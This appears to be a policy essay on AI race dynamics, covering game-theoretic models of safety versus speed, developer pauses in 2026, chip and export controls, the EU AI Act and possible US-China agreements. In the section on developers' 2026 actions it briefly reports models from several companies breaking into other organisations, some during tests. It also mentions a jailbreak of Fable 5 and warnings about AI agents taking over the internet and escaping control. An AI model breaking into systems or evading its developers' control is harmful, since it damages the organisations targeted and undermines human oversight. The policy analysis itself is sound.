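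More teams make the race more dangerous because the two most capable teams tend to be closer in capability. Suppose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one, and enmity is one. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the top team's average lead over the second is 1 ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number of teams, and the average safety level is the same. If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 1 ÷ n. At that level, a team's gain from making its system slightly safer would equal its loss from being less likely to win.

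| Teams | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any capability | Average risk if everybody knows them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

In the model, the race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand relative to their rivals. A team that knows it is only slightly ahead also knows how few precautions it can take without losing its lead. A team that knows it has a large lead can be very careful, but such leads are rare in a close field. By this logic, benchmarks that show rivals within weeks of each other could encourage the leader to take fewer safety precautions.

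The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that one winner takes everything and that any disaster harms every team equally. In reality, AI companies can share a market, and an attack on hospitals would leave most of them in business. The model also has teams choose only once, all at the same time, while a real company can see a rival speed up and respond, or slow down and wait to see whether the rival does too.

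### When rivals can slow down together

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for such responses. In its model, two firms can each change their speed of development at any time, from a full stop to a maximum speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the level that safety research can handle, there is some chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

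Fudenberg and Koh describe a pattern they call pacing, in which a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits for its rival or the research to catch up. Firms that are level with each other and with safety research advance together at the speed of that research. If they are already far ahead of it, they may keep racing, because safety research would take too long to catch up and their existing models would stay dangerous in the meantime. An agreement to slow down is therefore easier to sustain if it starts early.

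In a simplified version, suppose both firms' profits would grow by 30% a year if they raced and 15% if they kept pace with safety research, which here moves at half their top speed. If they start level with safety research, both do better by racing unless it adds a yearly disaster rate of at least 15%, which would offset the faster growth. If safety research could support 80% of top speed, profits would grow by 24% a year under pacing, and an added disaster rate of 6% would be enough to offset the gain from racing.

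At low risk, only racing is stable, meaning neither firm could gain by changing course alone. At high risk, only pacing, or holding back, is stable. In between, either can be stable, so two firms facing the same risk might race or hold back depending on what each expects the other to do. A public promise could help in this middle range if the other firm believes it, but a single broken promise could do a lot of damage. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour pacing, but even very fast safety research does not rule out a race.

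A firm is tempted to cheat if it can build a lead before its rival notices. In a second version of the model, a firm deploys each new capability after a fixed lag, and nobody outside the firm sees it until then. If the agreed speed is half of the maximum and the lag is six months, a cheating firm can be three months of full-speed work ahead by the time its rival sees the first sign of cheating. A longer lag makes cheating more attractive, so pacing is harder to sustain.

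When a company withholds a model from the public but uses it internally, rivals find it harder to tell how far ahead the company is. Withholding a model to protect hospitals, for example, can therefore make an agreement to slow down less stable. Independent evaluators inside each company could reduce this problem by reporting on unreleased models, if rivals trust the evaluators.

Openness helps in this model because the firms can respond to each other. The leader has less to gain from cheating if its rival can see it cheat and speed up. Openness does harm in *Racing to the Precipice* because firms there can't change course, so knowing that a rival is close only makes the leader more willing to take risks.

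Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, so firms that also cared about the public would slow down more readily. But the same assumption limits how well the result applies to misuse. If criminals used an AI model to shut down a hundred hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would bear most of the harm, and the developers' profits might barely fall. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits a catastrophe that would ruin the industry better than a steady rise in hacking. It also has only two firms, although they think the results might apply to competition between the United States and China.

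### What developers did in 2026

The nearest thing to a direct test came in August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept some conditions on access to their hacking capabilities afterwards. In October, Anthropic let more security professionals apply for access to Mythos but continued to vet them, and in November, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers.

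GLM-5.3 was not a very hard test of the companies' resolve, because both had stronger models by then and it had not matched everything they were withholding. They could also sell a protected version to the public and sell approved customers access to the restricted capabilities. A harder test would be a condition that stopped them from selling a model at all while a rival sold an equally good one.

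Developers give up more by pausing development than by restricting a release. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him, and Fudenberg and Koh add that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon did too. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

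OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that month for safety and security work, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). On 28 September it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this among incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations, several during tests.

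Those incidents may explain why these companies held back when they did. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt every firm makes pacing easier, and by September each company had seen its own model misbehave. But a company might also pause to avoid a lawsuit, calm its staff or stay ahead of regulators, and we can't tell from the timing which motive it had.

OpenAI's rivals did not pause when it did. Anthropic kept releasing models during the autumn, including updates to Mythos and Fable, as Scripps News notes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of its pause as a reason for common standards.

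On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, or how well it behaves as people intend. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal use of one.

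A six-week pause is long compared with the leads that AI companies hold. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it by pausing for six weeks.

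Anthropic was speeding up at the same time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had examined its internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. The delay gave safety staff more time, but even if all progress stopped for six weeks of the year, a company working at double speed would still get through about 1.8 times as much as it had the year before.

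Investors did not abandon Anthropic after the announcement. The company had raised $81 billion in a stock market debut on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, WPXI reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading is weak evidence of how much the lost time will hurt the company, and Amodei called the delays costly.

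Another of Anthropic's measures gives a rough idea of how far it will go alone. Amodei recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve its successors. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait and may lengthen it later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. With no assurance about its rivals, the company chose a wait about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he recommended for everyone.

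In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says competition can also raise standards. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices to attract staff and customers. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field.

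Soon after Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI made the same promise, which is some evidence for his view. But OpenAI could match the promise more easily than keep it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. If he is right, the evaluators may miss some of what a rival would need to know before trusting an agreement.

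By the end of November both companies were asking for rules that would cover everyone. Anthropic had already written in an October roadmap that policies on releasing dangerous models might need to come with measures on the speed of research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, the first of which would concern whether they can still reliably monitor what a model does.

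OpenAI suggested perplexity, the measure of how well a model predicts text, as part of a shared yardstick. It published its own progress on the measure even though competitors could learn from it, People Matters reports in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. A shared measure would help rivals see whether someone was speeding ahead, which the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis need to know to slow down together. But perplexity would be a poor guide to any one danger. Models with similar general scores can differ widely in hacking skill, as Meta's Muse Spark and GPT-5.4 did, so two models with the same perplexity could need very different safeguards.

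## Can governments stop the spread or bind every developer?

Only governments can impose the common rules that Anthropic and OpenAI want, but so far governments have mostly worked on the narrower goal of keeping chips, model weights and access away from people they don't trust.

### The case for nonproliferation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the main case for this approach in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They argue that great powers can restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, but that terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do.

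Hendrycks and his co-authors would start with the supply of chips. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". A seller would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip can also work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known places. It could shut down if somebody had moved it to the wrong country, or if it failed to renew a digital permit, much as an owner can disable a stolen iPhone. They expect these measures to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but not to stop all smuggling.

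Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to guard their weights against insiders and well-funded terrorists, though not against a superpower's spies. Security against those spies could take years to achieve and would drive away foreign researchers. Chinese nationals alone make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about publication than about theft by a rival state, because weights that anyone can download are "irreversibly proliferated". They propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist.

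For hosted models, they recommend filters, identity checks and compulsory tests of the safeguards. The government would run the tests because much of what is known about weapons of mass destruction is classified. They prefer liability to licensing. If somebody used a model to help make such a weapon, the law would presume that the model's developer was partly responsible. This would change the incentives of Commey's profit-maximising laboratory, which held back only when it bore a large enough share of the harm.

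### What each control can slow

Chip controls mainly slow the training of future substitutes. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computation used to train a model and its benchmark performance, so a developer with fewer chips should fall behind unless it finds more efficient methods. But the controls can't undo training that is already finished, and chips already exported keep working. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) compare exporting chips to releasing open weights because a government may be unable to reverse either.

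People also need chips to run a model, so tracking chips could stop a terrorist group from assembling the 64 accelerators that Kimi K3 requires. It would not stop the group from renting them, because a location check can confirm that a chip is in a lawful data centre in the right country, but not who is using it. Governments would have to require companies that rent out chips to check their customers' identities, and even that would do little about models small enough to run on modest hardware.

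Securing the weights and restricting hosted access can slow theft and distillation, but not a rival that trains and publishes its own model. A ban on publication could stop that rival only if it took effect before the release and covered every capable developer, because a single developer outside the ban could still supply the whole world.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject the comparison between AI and uranium in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that is very hard to get around. They see no equivalent for AI, because the main techniques are well known and other countries can match the best models within months.

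Governments seem able to control advanced chips as they control uranium, since chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. But every nuclear bomb needs its own uranium, so controlling the material limits the number of bombs. A developer needs a large cluster of chips to train a model once, after which anybody can copy the file for almost nothing. Chip controls can therefore limit the number of developers without limiting the number of users.

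Toner objects that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has also stayed roughly constant, while the computation needed for a given AI capability falls over time. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous skill takes 10,000 chips today and that this number falls by two-thirds each year. Training would take about 370 chips after three years and about 40 after five. Inspectors would have to extend their monitoring from a few giant data centres to universities and medium-sized companies.

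Peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are easier to separate than those of AI. Most power stations run on uranium enriched far less than a bomb requires, so inspectors can measure the difference. An inspector watching Anthropic train Mythos Preview would have seen only the training of a general-purpose model. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* suggests comparing AI to malware rather than uranium, and concentrating on monitoring and securing AI where people use it.

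The comparison with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is strongest on motives. The United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China to control these weapons out of self-preservation. After the Soviet collapse, it helped Russia secure its leftover uranium and chemical weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues think China has the same interest in keeping terrorists away from powerful AI. That is plausible for engineered diseases, which would cross borders, but less clear for hacking, which governments themselves find useful.

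Nuclear controls have also been imperfect. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, but President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Imperfect controls can still be worth having. Each failure would do more damage to AI controls, however, because anyone can download a model once its developer publishes the weights, whereas a country that builds a bomb doesn't make it available to everyone else.

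### The price of enforcement

Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation. They judge how extraordinary a government measure is by how much it acts on predicted harms, burdens people who did not cause those harms, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. By these tests, voluntary evaluation before release is fairly mild, and they accept it could give defenders more time. They call chip export controls modest.

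Kapoor and Narayanan worry about what would follow export controls. With open models only months behind, export controls alone can't keep a capability scarce. A government determined to keep it scarce would have to restrict open weights and even hosted access, and might also require licenses for releases or control the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of nonproliferation to say where they would stop.

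Critics point to the American government's attempt to control encryption. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors for the authorities and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. This example favours the critics because encryption mainly protects its users. Their other example, dynamite, fits their argument less well, because Americans accepted a large expansion of FBI surveillance after terrorists began using it.

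They also consider nonproliferation brittle. If it is the main defence, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could cause it to fail everywhere at once, and the damage would be worse if the government had neglected other defences.

Toner's objection is limited in scope. She writes that chip controls are useless for preventing anyone from stacking eight chips in a basement. They are more realistic for limiting who can build the clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips that train the newest models. They therefore suit a government worried about AI escaping its developers' control better than one worried about a novice hacker.

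In practice, the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Toner reads Hendrycks and his co-authors as wanting to prevent access indefinitely, but they concede that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and say it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Toner supports limited delays for the same purpose. They disagree about how much state control is justified to gain an extra month, which depends on whether anybody uses that month to prepare.

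The American record on preparation is discouraging. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that preparation requires Congress and many agencies to work together, whereas a president can restrict one company with a letter. According to the Stimson Center, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the federal agency that helps defend civilian computer systems. Export controls can give defenders more time, but that time is much less useful if the government also cuts their budget.

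### What governments did in 2026

The White House began with a mild measure, a 2 June executive order that created a process for developers to share new models with the government before release. The Stimson Center describes federal screening of up to 30 days, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment describe the process as voluntary. If open-weight rivals are four months behind, a full 30-day review uses up about a quarter of the lead.

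Ten days later, on 12 June, the government issued the much harsher order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The order covered even foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by shutting out every customer.

The government never published the order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export control law as the likely basis. That law lets the department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had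 often used such letters to block chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never on anything like this scale.

Anthropic said the jailbreak that prompted the order amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws, and the company said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, but the government offered no public evidence against this account. Anthropic also said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

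The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The government had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). It lifted that restriction at about the same time.

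On the fourth day of the ban, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. For two weeks, an American hospital could download a Chinese model without effective safeguards but could not use the American model that had them. The ban did not cover Z.ai, and no later order could have recalled the weights once they were public.

Such improvised orders can also discourage honesty. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that a company that discovers that its next model has a dangerous biological ability might hesitate to tell the government if the likely response is an arbitrary ban. The government would then have less time to prepare defences.

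In late September the administration returned to voluntary measures. President Trump and six American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". No Chinese developer signed it, and nobody can enforce it in court.

A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. These could help the two governments avoid misunderstandings after an attack, but they don't limit what either country's developers may train or publish.

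The European Union has the broadest legal powers. Its AI Act covers any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Publishing the weights exempts smaller models from some of the law's requirements, but not models that pose a systemic risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their global annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. It can also order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

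| Measure | Legally binding? | Does it bind foreign developers? | Does it bind open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | Yes | Indirectly, by limiting the chips they can buy | No |
| Export order of 12 June | Yes, for 18 days | No, only Anthropic | No |
| US review before release | No | No | No |
| White House accord | No | No, only American companies signed | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, if they offer the model in the EU | Yes for the most capable models, but nobody can recall the copies |
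| US-China dialogue | No | No | No |

None of these measures could have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 outside Europe in August. The EU could make it costly for a company to publish a dangerous model and still do business there. That matters to a firm that wants European customers, but not to a criminal gang with a downloaded copy.

### What a binding agreement would need

Most developers near the frontier are in China and the United States, so an agreement between the two countries would cover much of what the EU can't reach. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an agreement in which a leading country and a follower both pause the development of more capable AI. Gan asks how long each would have to respond if the other cheated.

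In his example, the follower is six months behind. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would still need 12 months to catch up, because about 81% of its progress initially comes from diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, since there is less left to copy. In a simplified version with constant research speed:

Catch-up time in months = ln(1 + u) ÷ d

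Here d is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. When the leader stops, the follower's progress from diffusion is u times its progress from its own research. If d is 13% and u is four, the follower catches up in about 12 months, twice its original lag.

A pause by the leader alone would therefore have to be short. Some domestic rules could even increase the risk. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader obeys a ceiling on monthly risk while the follower keeps racing. The ceiling slows the leader most when its models are very capable, which lets the reckless follower catch up, and the overall chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%.

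If both countries pause and comply, neither gains on the other. But they keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project launched later in the pause would have more chips and move faster. The follower would need 12 months to overtake the leader if it started a secret project on the first day of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it started two years in.

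Gan assigns each outcome a value to work out whether a country would gain by cheating. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and one that is caught in time gets 1.0 because both then race. With these numbers, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. At that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

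Neither country will pay more for inspections than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. In the example, inspections at that price catch a cheater after 18 months on average, so they have a 32% chance of catching it in time only if inspectors have at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to overtake in secret | Average time to detection needed to deter it | Value of the agreement after inspection costs |
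|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile shortly after month 18. Halving the cost of inspections extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents it from starting. A country that needs two months to restart its own programme after discovering a violation can rely on the agreement only until month 10.9. A verified commitment to do equal amounts of safety research extends the agreement to month 25.5 because it makes complying safer and more valuable.

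A follower more similar to the leader could overtake it sooner. If the follower had as many chips as the leader and was still six months behind, it could overtake in 4.4 months, and inspections at the original price could not support any agreement. Using secrecy to halve the rate at which the leader's methods spread would add 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, more than twice the 1.3 months added by halving the growth of its research capacity.

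In Gan's equations, the follower's catch-up time changes only because computing power keeps growing, so an agreement that also stopped that growth would leave it at 12 months. Chip controls may therefore be more useful for verifying an agreement than for keeping a published model from criminals. Toner is sceptical about using location checks against terrorists but thinks such features could help verify agreements between the United States and China if engineers can make them work.

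Gan chose all these values for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. He includes only two countries and is concerned with loss of control over AI. A pause of this kind would not remove GLM-5.3 from computers that already have it, and a developer in a third country could continue.

Breaches of an agreement on publication would be easier to detect than secret training, because anyone can see when a company has published a model's weights, but by then it is too late to respond. To keep dangerous open-weight models from being published, testers whom both countries trust would need to check models before release against a threshold the countries had agreed in advance. The agreement would also have to bring in other countries as their companies became able to afford the training.

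### Whether rivals have reason to agree

People who want their country to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. AGI here means a system at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this view with a table of payoffs for two countries. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

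Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute these payoffs because racing increases dangers that would also hit the winner, such as losing control of its own AI or provoking a frightened rival into a preventive war. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI could completely dominate the others. Suppose the value of racing alone is therefore 2.5 (an invented figure) rather than 4. Each country would then prefer to hold back as long as the other did. If it expected the other to race, it would still race too, because racing would be worth 2 and holding back would be worth nothing.

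In his example, Gan assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe if only one country advances. If both governments believed the chance was 34%, the value of successful cheating would fall from 3.2 to 2.5, the same as complying, and neither would have a reason to cheat, even without inspections. Persuading governments that the danger is real could therefore reduce the need for inspections, and shared evidence from incidents might help persuade them.

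Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified against an opponent who was certain to race. They consider that certainty implausible, partly because a country's own behaviour influences its rival. If the American government announces a race, it becomes harder for anyone in Beijing to argue for restraint, and a Chinese announcement has the same effect in Washington.

Their argument applies less well to misuse, because hacking a hospital is disastrous for its patients but doesn't threaten the survival of the country whose developers published the model. China would also give up more than the United States under a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models, because its companies win users abroad by publishing models that people can adapt cheaply. China would presumably want something in return, such as chips or guaranteed access to American models.

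### Who gets cut off

That last concession would address a wider complaint about state-managed access. The Stimson Center argues that export controls and restricted releases give a few American companies and agencies power over AI. When the government shut foreigners out of Fable 5 in June, other countries learned that it could do so overnight. They may respond by choosing Chinese models, many of which have open weights and weaker safeguards.

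The order came during a public dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War over military uses of Claude. The department had declared the company a supply chain risk in February, so some observers suspected that the government was punishing it. The order's secrecy makes it impossible to tell whether they were right, which is a reason to prefer a statute with published standards and a right of appeal.

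In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects access to the best models to become scarce even without such conflicts, because developers worry about misuse and distillation and lack the chips to serve everyone. Leicht also expects that once officials have a say in who gets a model, they will use that power as leverage in trade and other disputes.

He describes a queue in which American security agencies would get a new model first, then trusted defenders, most of them American, and then customers who pass strict checks. Everyone else would get limited products until the next model entered the queue. The agencies have mixed motives because they keep some software flaws secret for their own spying. An agency that learned a model could find those flaws might want to delay the model's release to protect its spying rather than to protect hospitals.

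Delaying release undermines its own purpose in the countries that get access last. Attackers can reach a hospital in Nairobi as easily as one in Boston, but the Nairobi hospital's defenders may get the model months later, or never. By June, Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to more than 15 countries, which still left out most of the world.

Leicht suggests that allied countries bargain for access. A government could offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in exchange for a contract that guarantees its people the newest models. A company that broke the contract would lose power to an expensive data centre, so it would have a strong reason to lobby against any order from Washington to cut off the ally. A country without spare energy has less to offer, and an open-weight model may be the only capable model its hospitals can use that no foreign government can switch off.
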